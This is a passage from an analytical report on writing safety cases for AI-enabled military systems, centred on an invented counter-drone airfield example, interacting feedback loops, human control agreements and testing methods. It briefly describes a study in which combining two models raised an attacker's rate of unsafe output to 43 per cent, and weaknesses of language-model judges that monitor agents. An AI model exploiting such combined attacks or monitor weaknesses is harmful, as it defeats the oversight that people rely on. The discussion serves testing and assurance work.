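The objection weakens the link between the experiments and real crises, but an AI adviser can still influence officials' decisions. It may summarise the rival's movements, choose which options to list first, or estimate how likely an attack is. If it presents a rival's reaction as new evidence of hostile intent, a careful official could make the warning mistake without asking the adviser what to do. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that such tools will be fundamentally destabilising because they replace human empathy and critical thinking. His argument is theoretical, and in the experiments with soldiers described earlier, participants often resisted a machine's advice.

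Payne describes a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with people in crisis exercises, giving both the same briefings and options, and notes that such systematic comparisons are still scarce.

In these comparisons, the model still makes the leader's decisions. A better test would give some teams of officials a model as an adviser and others only their usual staff, put both through the same false alarm, and compare how far they escalate. Until someone runs such a test, an author can cite the existing experiments as a reason to examine an advisory tool, but not as an estimate of how often it would cause escalation.

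### Human control of nuclear use

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a broader understanding between them, that military AI decisions should involve humans (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

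Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Jamming a drone is a military decision but probably not a major action, so the second version may not cover it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Nobody outside the two governments can therefore check which version they agreed to.

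*Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin signed up to a joint declaration at the same summit, repeating the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The report mentions no commitment on AI in that declaration. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

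Keeping a person in charge of the final decision would prevent a machine from launching on its own, but a machine could still raise a false alarm, and a jammer could still start the loop at the border. Human control helped in 1983 because Petrov doubted what he saw. An official may not doubt the same alarm if it appears with "91 per cent" next to it.

### The REAIM declaration

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits try to set common standards for many countries. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, governments considered a 20-point declaration that is not legally binding. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), the declaration covers human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training.

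The A Coruña Declaration has less support than the earlier declarations. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements by late February from the 85 states that attended, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45, including three nuclear powers: Britain, France and Pakistan. The United States, China and Russia are not on the list.

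The summit's expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use and a permanent forum for dialogue, but RSIS points out that the declaration contains neither. The author of a British project's safety case can cite the declaration as a statement of policy, but it gives no reason to assume that a rival follows the same rules.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are also working on a way to warn each other. In late September 2026, they agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November, according to both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

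Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as a proposal, so a safety case written now should not rely on it.

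It is also unclear which incidents the channel would cover. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Jamming at an airfield might fall below that threshold, and the country across the border may not be China or the United States, the two countries planning the channel.

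Even a working channel can carry false reassurance. Suppose that after an alarm, officials put the probability of attack at 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one. The rival then calls to say that its drones crossed the border by accident. If a peaceful rival would always make that call and an attacker would make it half the time, the odds of attack fall only to five to one, or 83 per cent. Suppose the rival also pulls its aircraft back from the border. If a peaceful rival would always do this and an attacker would do it only one time in 100, the odds fall to one to 20, or about 5 per cent. Messages are therefore most useful when they come with an action that an attacker would be reluctant to take.

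The message also has to arrive in time. The airfield's crisis loop takes between a few hours and two days, which is long enough for the two headquarters to talk if they have agreed beforehand whom to call. A missile warning leaves only minutes, so officers have to rely on whatever checks they already have.

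## Testing how the loops combine

If two headquarters know whom to call, they may be able to slow the crisis loop, but the airfield's other loops keep running while they talk. The enemy may send decoys in the same month that operators begin to check less and the commander drops a second approval. Even if each loop stays within the limit that the safety case sets for it, the loops together can cause far more harm than the case's author meant to accept.

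### A year of false alerts

This example uses invented figures. The airfield's radar picks up 100 harmless tracks a day, or 36,500 a year. The software labels 0.1 per cent of them hostile, which makes 36.5 false alerts. The operator rejects 95 per cent of those and approves the rest, so the number of wrongful engagements in a year is

36,500 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 1.8.

Suppose the safety case allows up to 25 a year, on the grounds that almost all of them would be brief jamming aimed at birds.

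| Condition | False-alert rate | False alerts rejected | Wrongful engagements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 95% | 1.8 |
| Deception only | 1% | 95% | 18 |
| Over-reliance only | 0.1% | 80% | 7 |
| Deception and over-reliance | 1% | 80% | 73 |
| Automatic mode only | 0.1% | None | 37 |
| Automatic mode and deception | 1% | None | 365 |

Deception alone and over-reliance alone both stay within the limit, but together they exceed it. Deception produces ten times as many false alerts, and the less careful operator approves four times as large a share of them, so wrongful engagements rise to 40 times the normal figure, or 73. Adding the two increases to the normal figure, instead of multiplying the rates, would give about 24 and make the airfield appear safe enough.

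Even 73 could be too low, because it is based on the operator rejecting 80 per cent of false alerts whatever caused them. A good decoy also looks like a drone on camera, so she may reject a smaller share of the extra alerts that deception causes. If she rejects only 60 per cent of them, the total is about 139.

During a massed attack, the commander might switch the system to automatic mode, which lets it fire without approval for half an hour. The enemy also has the most reason to send decoys during such an attack. If 100 harmless objects were in the air during that half-hour, the system would engage one of them on average.

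Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a combination failed in this way. It used two language models that seemed safe. An attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone, but 43 per cent of the time by using both together. The experiment did not involve a military system, so it supports the principle but not any particular number for the airfield.

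### When operators stop believing the alerts

Deception can also make operators too sceptical. Suppose the software correctly flags 200 hostile drones a year, and false alerts make up about 15 per cent of all alerts under normal conditions but 65 per cent under deception. The operator then has good reason to doubt each alert.

If her doubts lead her to reject 99 per cent of false alerts instead of 95, wrongful engagements under deception fall from 18 to about four a year. But if she also rejects 30 per cent of correct alerts instead of 5, the number of hostile drones she leaves alone rises from 10 to 60. A reviewer who counts only wrongful engagements would see an improvement and miss the increase in hostile drones left alone.

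Whether operators come to trust the software more or less depends partly on what they learn after an alert. A false alert lowers their trust if the camera clearly shows a bird. But if they jam a decoy and the log records it as a hostile drone, the deception makes the software look more accurate. Testers therefore have to count both wrongful engagements and missed drones for each operator.

### Loops that feed each other

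In the table, the effects of deception and over-reliance multiply even though neither causes the other. Some loops also drive each other. An approved false alert can enter the log as a hostile drone, which distorts the next retraining. That log entry also counts as a success, so operators see a better record and check less.

Suppose some wrongful engagements are caused by retraining and others by poor checking, and each one leads to 0.6 more of the same kind the following month. Either loop alone would turn an initial ten into a total of 25 and then stop. If each wrongful engagement also leads to 0.5 of the other kind, the two loops together behave like one with a gain of 1.1, so the first ten lead to 11 more in the second month, 12.1 in the third, and so on without limit.

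For two reinforcing loops with gains g₁ and g₂, both below 1, let c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly each affects the other. The total levels off only if

c₁ × c₂ < (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂).

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.16. Halving c₁ and c₂ to 0.25 each would make the left side about 0.06, so the total would level off, but at about 67 instead of 25. A loop register with one row per loop has no place for these cross-effects, so its author should add a column listing which other loops each loop affects.

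### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, automated systems in financial markets followed their instructions and together caused a crash. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

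According to these findings, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. in New York. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The group's program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were among the first buyers. They then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that this "hot potato" trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

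An illustrative calculation shows how the two kinds of trading could interact. Each contract the fund sells adds one to the volume, or 1 + h if other traders resell it h times within the minute. The program then sells 0.09 × (1 + h) more contracts in the next minute. This number is the gain, which is 0.09 with no resales, 0.54 with five and 0.99 with ten.

By 2.45 p.m., offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. That was more than 1 per cent of the index. An automatic rule then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place or cancel orders. Prices stabilised afterwards, and by 3.08 p.m. the E-mini had nearly recovered. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in other securities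 had gone through at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Someone who had tested their programs on the previous three days would have seen much the same behaviour and no crash. The short-term intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The firms could each sensibly limit their own risk and together still leave the market without enough buyers.

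### Where the comparison with war fails

The crash is good evidence that systems can combine badly without any of them malfunctioning, but war has no equivalent of the five-second trading pause that ended it. The exchange could impose that pause because it ran the market on which every E-mini trade took place, and buyers and sellers both had to follow its rules. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out that battlefields lack such circuit breakers. No neutral body can order the airfield and the enemy's drone unit to stop, and the enemy may want the damage that a pause would prevent.

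An article in Defense One (2015) suggests that a person in the loop can serve as a "human circuit breaker". The operator at the airfield has this role, but over-reliance quadruples the number of false alerts that get past her.

The airfield can still limit its own system, for instance by ending automatic mode after three engagements in ten minutes. An enemy who learns the rule could trigger it with three cheap decoys and then attack. Testers should let the opposing team try this before the safety case relies on the limit.

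### What models can show

A *system dynamics model* lets a modeller study several loops together with few resources. The modeller represents things that build up, such as trust or workload, as *stocks*, and the rates at which they change as *flows*.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a person and an AI system that learn from each other while planning an attack. The model's stocks are the person's expertise and workload, the AI's competence and authority, their shared awareness of the situation, and the person's trust. In the fictional test case, the pair have an hour to plan a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city. They must judge whether the attack would be proportionate by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

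The AI's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Uncertainty would have to be about three times as high to cancel the other two terms, so it does little to slow the rise until trust or awareness falls. In the simulation, trust collapsed before oversight could gradually reduce the AI's authority, and authority then dropped sharply. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the hour.

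These values come from a simulation whose starting figures Maathuis and Cools assumed instead of measuring in a real headquarters. They wrote into the equations that authority falls under uncertainty, yet they count this result in the model's favour because it matches doctrine. Uncertainty is also fixed in the test case, so no enemy reacts to the team's decisions. A project team could use such a model to find which assumptions matter most, but should not cite the 44 per cent in a safety case.

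An *agent-based model* simulates individuals instead of totals. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 civilian users who could do a task themselves, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. The over-reliance score, which gives more weight to unchecked answers that were more wrong, rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51 when users became more likely to accept answers unchecked after seeing others do so. At the airfield, this would be a reason to test operators in a shared control room as well as alone.

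Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms, not as a forecast. In a simplified version of the equations, over-reliance can jump from one level to another, but in the full simulation it changed more smoothly, partly because the simulated users differed from one another. The formula for two loops above treats all operators as one, so it may also show a jump where the real change would be gradual.

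### Exercises with an adaptive opposing team

Exercises with real operators can measure some of the values that modellers otherwise have to assume. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, calls for early testing of calibrated trust and of emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts of a system work together. Testing deception and trust separately would miss the combination that leads to 73 wrongful engagements.

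Testers have little experience of such combinations. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called SABER to develop red teams that attack AI-enabled battlefield systems. Its manager, Bastian, says researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm.

Each SABER experiment will last at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A week may be long enough for an opposing team to find a deception and repeat it, but the airfield's operator loop takes one to four weeks to complete, and the command loop takes months.

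Testers can work around this by preparing the slower loops in advance. For a month before the exercise, they could randomly assign operators to practise with software that is almost always right or with software that makes frequent, visible mistakes. The commander could start with rules as relaxed as they might become after six months without complaints. During the exercise, the opposing team would learn each night which drones got through and change its plan. On some days it should repeat a fixed plan instead, so that the testers can estimate how much its adaptation affects the results.

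A *stress test* of two loops needs four conditions: normal, each change alone, and both together. In the airfield example, deception alone multiplies wrongful engagements by 10 and over-reliance alone by 4. If both together multiply them by well over 40, each change is making the other worse. Planting 100 false alerts in each condition would be enough to distinguish an operator approval rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent, provided the results are independent.

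Wargames suit the command and crisis loops because testers can't start a real crisis to measure them. Players play the airfield commander and the rival government, and umpires show each side only what it would see. A game might reveal a path missing from the loop register, such as a commander who switches to automatic mode because patrols have increased. But five games without escalation are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true escalation rate of up to 45 per cent.

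### Which pairs to test first

Five loops make ten pairs, and few projects can run a full exercise for each. Testers should start with pairs in which one loop produces more errors and the other weakens the check that should stop them. They should rank these pairs by the predicted harm when both loops are at their worst, and move a pair up if the same event could set off both. If nobody can estimate the harm, they should treat it as high.

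At the airfield, this rule means testing the sensor and command loops together first. Deception in automatic mode has the highest predicted total, 365 a year, and a massed attack could cause both the deception and the switch to automatic mode. The sensor and operator loops come next, with a predicted 73 a year. The operator and command loops can be tested later, because nobody checks recommendations in automatic mode and a less careful operator adds nothing to the 37. The crisis and command loops need an early wargame because the gain of the crisis loop is unknown.

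*Combinatorial interaction testing* can check the remaining pairs of loops for problems in fewer runs than testing every combination. If each of the five loops has two settings, normal and degraded, six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings, while covering every combination takes 32. Richard and colleagues caution that the method assumes failures come from only a few factors acting together, and that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents. They also report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so testers would need to repeat each run.

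Three changes can also fail together when every pair of them passes. Suppose a second person has to agree to every engagement at the airfield and independently rejects 90 per cent of the false alerts that the operator approves. Deception and over-reliance together then lead to seven wrongful engagements a year. If the commander drops the second person, deception alone leads to 18 and over-reliance alone to seven. Every pair of changes stays under the limit of 25, but all three together lead to 73.

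## Writing the scope statement: what to claim, assume, assign or leave out

A reader who checks the airfield's loops one or two at a time would miss the combination that leads to 73 wrongful engagements a year. The safety case therefore needs a *scope statement* that lists every loop in one place, with how far each can go before the claims stop being true and who is responsible for it.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, notes that almost any system can be unsafe if people use it unsuitably, and challenges readers to argue that even a house brick is safe. He therefore expects a safety case to state specific inclusions and exclusions, and gives sabotage as an example. The exclusions should come from the loop register, not from a template, because an author who copied an exclusion for sabotage from a civilian safety case could leave out the airfield's main threat,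 an enemy who interferes with the sensors.

### The four treatments

Each loop in the register gets one of four treatments:

- **Claimed:** the author states a limit that the loop will not exceed and gives evidence for it.
- **Assumed:** the author relies on a limit that nobody has yet demonstrated but that somebody can monitor.
- **Assigned:** a named person covers the loop in a separate safety case.
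- **Left out:** the author records the reason, the possible harm and the person who accepts the risk.

Four questions, asked in this order, are usually enough to choose between them.

1. **Does the evidence cover several trips round the loop, or the worst that the loop can do?** If so, the author can claim it. A two-week trial is too short for an operator loop that takes up to four weeks per trip. Testers can sometimes avoid the wait by testing the worst case. Separate false-alert limits for each listed type of object do this, since they hold whatever mix of those types the enemy sends.
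2. **Does somebody else control the loop, and have they agreed in writing to cover it?** If so, the author can assign it. The other safety case must exist and must include the same condition in the same words. Otherwise, each author may believe that the other has dealt with it.
3. **Can somebody detect a change before the loop uses up the safety margin?** If so, the author can assume a limit. Suppose an operator's rejection rate could fall by at most five percentage points a week. It would take three weeks to fall from 95 per cent to a limit of 80. A weekly check could catch the fall in time, but a quarterly check might come ten weeks too late.
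4. **Is the answer to all three questions no?** Then the loop is left out, whatever the author would prefer to call it.

An assumption that could become false without anybody noticing is really an exclusion, and somebody should have to accept the risk. An author under pressure may be tempted to list every difficult loop as an assumption, because an assumption needs neither evidence nor a signature.

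Some loops need more than one treatment. For example, the airfield's contractor can test live deception against a list of decoys but has no evidence about decoys that nobody has invented yet.

### Drawing the argument

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) represents a safety argument as a diagram. The author puts a claim (a "goal" in GSN) at the top and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In Kelly's example, the top claim is that the control software of a press has no faults. One of the smaller claims is that only a component failure can make the press close unexpectedly after the point where it can no longer stop. A fault tree and test results support that claim.

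The symbols let a reader see which treatment the author has chosen.

| Element | Symbol | Airfield example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The system and its operators engage fewer than 25 non-hostile objects a year |
| Strategy (how the author breaks a claim down) | Parallelogram | Argue separately about false alerts and about the operator's check |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of the track test |
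| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | The airfield's operating rules and the scope statement |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Each operator rejects at least 80 per cent of false alerts |
| Away goal (a claim that another safety case supports) | Rectangle that names the other case | The commander limits the use of automatic mode |
| Undeveloped claim | Goal with a small diamond beneath it | The neighbouring government does not mistake jamming for an attack |

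The diamond means that the author has not yet supported the claim, and it looks the same whether support will come later or never. For an excluded loop, the author should therefore attach a context box that refers to the signed exclusion. Before the system enters service, a reviewer can look for any diamond that has neither evidence nor a signature.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says that a claim should be a single statement that is either true or false. "System X is acceptably safe" is weaker than "System X is acceptably safe to operate within Operating Concept Y", and the writer must then state where to find Operating Concept Y. Early in a project, assumptions may support much of the diagram, but evidence from testing and analysis should replace them as the project continues.

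The guidance also ranks types of argument. Formal proof and repeatable measurement are the strongest, followed by statistics, independent review and, last, indirect support such as the competence of staff. At the airfield, engineers could prove that the software cannot fire an interceptor until someone presses the approval button. They would need statistics for the false-alert rate. Any argument about the neighbouring government would probably rely on indirect support.

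The UK Ministry of Defence warns that GSN can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing from an argument than to check what is there. A reviewer should therefore go through the loop register row by row and look for each entry in the GSN diagram.

### Rewriting "safe with a human in the loop"

Suppose the contractor's first draft claims, "The system is safe with a human in the loop." Nobody could disprove this, because almost every word leaves something unspecified.

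| Words in the draft | What a reader needs to know | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "The system" | Does this include the operators, and which software version? | The equipment, its operators and any software version that has passed the track test |
| "is safe" | Safe from what harm, and how much of it is acceptable? | Fewer than 25 engagements of non-hostile objects a year |
| "with a human in the loop" | What does the person do? | A trained operator approves or rejects every engagement |
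| Nothing | Where, and in what traffic? | At this airfield, with no more than 100 harmless tracks a day on average |

The bounded claim then reads:

*At this airfield, while a trained operator approves or rejects every engagement and harmless tracks average no more than 100 a day, the counter-drone system and its operators engage fewer than 25 non-hostile objects a year, using any software version that has passed the track test.*

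This is longer and less reassuring, but someone could test it by counting the engagements. It also leaves out automatic mode, because nobody approves engagements in that mode.

The claim depends on both the false-alert rate and the share of false alerts that operators reject, so the author has to set limits for the two figures together. Suppose the author instead works out each limit while holding the other figure at its normal value. If operators reject the normal 95 per cent of false alerts, the false-alert rate could rise to 1.3 per cent and the total would still be about 24 engagements a year. If the false-alert rate stays at its normal 0.1 per cent, operators could reject as few as 35 per cent with the same total. But with both figures at those limits, the total would be about 308.

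Limits of 0.3 per cent for false alerts and 80 per cent for rejections avoid this problem. The worst total they allow is

36,500 × 0.003 × 0.20 ≈ 22.

The claim would then hold with both figures at their limits, but with little room for extra traffic. At 115 harmless tracks a day, the total would pass 25, so the claim includes a limit on tracks.

The author needs two further claims alongside this one. The first should limit how many correct recommendations operators reject, because they could otherwise meet the limit of 25 by rejecting everything. The second is needed because the limit of 25 gives every engagement the same weight, although firing an interceptor at the air ambulance is far worse than aiming a jammer at a bird. It could state that the software cannot fire an interceptor along the ambulance's route until two people have approved the launch. Engineers can build that rule into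 the software and test it directly.

### The completed scope statement

The airfield's scope statement could look like this, again with invented figures.

| Loop | Treatment | What the author states | Evidence or warning sign | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Claimed | The false-alert rate is below 0.3% for each listed type of harmless object or decoy. Retraining uses only log entries that an outside source has confirmed. | Each software version labels none of 1,000 independent tracks of each type hostile | Contractor's data lead |
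| Operator | Assumed | Each operator rejects at least 80% of false alerts, including those from decoys, and at most 10% of correct recommendations. | Rejects at least 45 of 50 planted false alerts every four weeks; time spent on the camera picture, checked weekly | Airfield training officer |
| Command | Assigned | The operating safety case covers automatic mode and any change to who approves engagements or how long they have. | Any engagement without an operator's recorded approval | Airfield commander, who has agreed in writing |
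| Adversary | Assumed | At most one in ten drones found near the airfield is of a type, or flew a route, that was absent from the trial. | Weekly count, including drones that got through | Intelligence officer |
| Crisis | Left out | Reason: nobody has measured how the neighbouring government reacts to jamming. Possible harm: an exchange of fire that kills up to 200 people on both sides of the border. | The author will reconsider after six months of patrol counts | Commander of the operational headquarters, who accepts the risk |

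The numbers in the operator row come from the same kind of calculation as those for the clean tracks. An operator who typically rejects only 80 per cent of false alerts would pass the check, by rejecting at least 45 out of 50, less than 5 per cent of the time. However, an operator who typically rejects 90 per cent would fail about 38 per cent of the time. A failed check is therefore a reason to test that operator again, but it doesn't prove that her attention has slipped.

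The operator row could change from assumed to claimed after three months of planted alerts, when the airfield would have results from at least three cycles of the loop. Until then, the contractor shouldn't present the 80 per cent figure as a test result.

The command row still leaves the contractor assuming that the commander's safety case is sound. If the commander introduces automatic mode without updating that case, the contractor's claim no longer describes how the airfield uses the system. Every limit in the table also needs an agreed response for when someone finds it has been crossed.

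### What testing can support for AI agents

Broad claims are even harder to support for software agents in a headquarters, because these agents choose their own steps. Richard and colleagues examined this problem in their August 2026 review of testing practices for agents in command and control.

The study screened 26 documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It extracted 240 practices from them, counting a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, when they examine it and what standard they apply. The study also included interviews with about a dozen experts. It then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that the properties of agents weaken.

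| What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack are both "reassignments", but the second could leave troops exposed |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent decides which sensors and reports to consult |
| The system's connections to other systems are fixed | An ally's system joins the network after testing and brings its own rules of engagement |
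| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory grows and alters its behaviour, although the software version is the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and the commander can't tell whether it used new intelligence or misread the order |
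| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Separate agents produce sound plans for supply, strikes and surveillance, but the plans rely on different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent produces recommendations faster than an officer can review them |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. One such claim would limit the agent to a stated role, such as advising on supply in a particular operation. Developers of self-driving cars already define such limits by weather, road type and speed, but a battlefield with an active enemy is harder to describe in advance.

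Another narrow claim would cover the steps the agent takes as well as its final answer. Testers can use a second language model to judge those steps, though this adds a source of error. The review cites a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. A rule that blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them is easier to test. Testers can also run the same task many times, with the same software, tools and starting memory, and report how much the results vary.

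The review supports its warning about broad claims better than it supports the promise of narrow ones. Richard and colleagues ran no tests, and many of the methods they recommend come from preprints and have not been validated in command and control. They also reviewed only public documents, so classified programmes may have already solved some of these problems. A safety case can cite the review as a reason to bound its claim, but it still needs evidence from the system itself.

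Their treatment of human supervision is a useful example of a declared exclusion. They list it among the eight assumptions but do not assess how testers could restore it, explaining that this would require experiments with people, which their documents did not cover, and a stable measure of the agent's performance. They call it the largest gap and say that until criteria exist, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator is exercising control. An author therefore cannot use the review to support the operator row of a scope statement.

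### How AI companies explain what they leave out

Few documents explain their exclusions that clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) rated 12 AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, including whether each company clearly justifies and documents the risks it leaves out.

OpenAI scored 50 per cent on this criterion, and Anthropic and G42 scored 25 per cent. Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 10 per cent, while Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Magic and Naver scored zero. The median was 10 per cent. If a military agent runs on a model from one of these companies, whoever writes its safety case needs to find out which risks the company did not consider.

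To score well, a company that leaves out a major risk has to support that decision with research, a published account of its own analysis or a review by named outside experts. It gets further credit for saying what would make it start monitoring the risk. The airfield's crisis row meets the last condition because it includes a plan to reconsider after six months, but it would score poorly on the rest until the author attached an analysis or an outside review.

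Two of the examples show how an explanation can fall short. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta give criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible and severe, but do not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere rejects some risks by name, including nuclear and radiological ones, because it considers studies of them immature. Immature research leaves the size of a risk uncertain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The same applies to the airfield, where nobody has measured the neighbour's reaction to jamming.

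These scores are rough. The raters read only the published policies and checked whether commitments were present, without judging their quality. SaferAI, which produced the rating, had also helped G42 write its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the raters had scored. Companies also earn credit under the criterion for covering all the main risks, and the raters describe Google DeepMind as the only company to cover all four areas they suggested, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 10 per cent. An author will find the criterion more useful as a checklist than the scores as a ranking.

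### How far a safety case should reach

Even when an exclusion is well justified, people can dispute whether the author should have been allowed to make it. For the airfield, that dispute is about excluding the crisis loop.

The argument for leaving out a feedback loop that runs through a foreign government is that a supplier cannot produce evidence about that government. Dobbe explains that designers can turn each hazard into a requirement if they draw the system boundary around what they can partly control, but no requirement in the contract can bind a foreign government.

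An unsupported estimate could also dominate the case's total risk. Suppose tests suggest that wrongful engagements will cause an average of 0.05 deaths a year. Suppose also that escalation with the neighbour could kill 200 people and has an annual probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Escalation then adds between 0.02 and 2 deaths a year, for a total of 0.07 to 2.05. Nearly all of that range comes from the guess about escalation, so better tests of the radar would hardly narrow it.

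But leaving escalation out is dangerous because, by the same figures, the excluded harm could be 40 times as large as the harm the contractor measured. A reader who saw only the 0.05 would know nothing about what may be the larger risk.

People who want the safety case to cover strategic effects can also point out that the supplier is not the only one with control. Dobbe argues that hazard analysis is incomplete unless it includes the institutions around a system, because designers do not control all the conditions that lead to accidents. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that a risk classification system had played a part. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe thinks an analysis of the system should have included what a wrong classification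 would do to a family.

The comparison with the airfield holds only in part. The Dutch government ran both the classification and the debt collection, so it could have stopped the harm at either point. The British government can set rules for jamming near the border, but it can't decide how its neighbour responds. This suggests splitting the crisis row. The contractor can measure the strength of the jamming signal at the border and claim that it stays below an agreed level. The operational headquarters can take responsibility for when jamming is allowed. Then only the neighbour's reaction has to be left out.

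Another objection is that dividing the problem this way is itself dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for separate stages of an AI model's development, because nobody then evaluates the system as a whole. They also describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. At the airfield, the contractor's case and the commander's case could easily each be correct while nobody assesses the combined risk from deception, over-reliance and a missing second approver.

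In a related argument about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have loosened the meaning of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", which gives systems only a "veneer of safety". They object to weaker definitions rather than narrow scope, but a sound case for a small part of the problem could mislead a reader in the same way. Both papers argue from principle and don't measure how readers react. The West Point experiment offers a little evidence for this concern, since cadets followed advice more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

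Widening the case would not fix this on its own, because an author who included the neighbour's reaction without evidence would also be writing paper safety. Feakins and colleagues want better safety cases rather than none. It would be more practical to make one person responsible for the total across all the separate cases. At the airfield, that person would check that the contractor's limits and the commander's rules together keep wrongful engagements below 25 a year.

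On balance, the scope statement should include any part of a strategic loop that the supplier or its own government controls, and explicitly exclude the rest. Stating the exclusion lets a reviewer object to the gap and another organisation take responsibility for it. It also prevents a commander from saying later that nobody mentioned the risk.

Declaring the exclusion does not make the neighbour less likely to open fire. If the excluded harm could be far larger than the measured harm, the safety case may show that the equipment is fit to buy, but it can't show that using it near the border is acceptable. Someone has to make that decision on other grounds, such as intelligence about the neighbour and the cost of using interceptors instead of jamming.

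Who accepts the risk therefore matters as much as the wording. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk but let others decide whether to accept it. By that standard, the contractor should not sign for the crisis row. The commander of the operational headquarters is a better choice, because he can order the jamming to stop. But some of the 200 people at risk live across the border, and nobody who signs the scope statement is accountable to them.

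## Keeping the scope statement valid and reviewing it

The commander's signature shows that he accepted the crisis row on the day he signed it. Over the next eight months, the contractor retrains the software eight times, two of the airfield's four operators leave, and the enemy's drone unit receives a new type of drone. Some rows of the scope statement may no longer be true after these changes, even though its text is the same.

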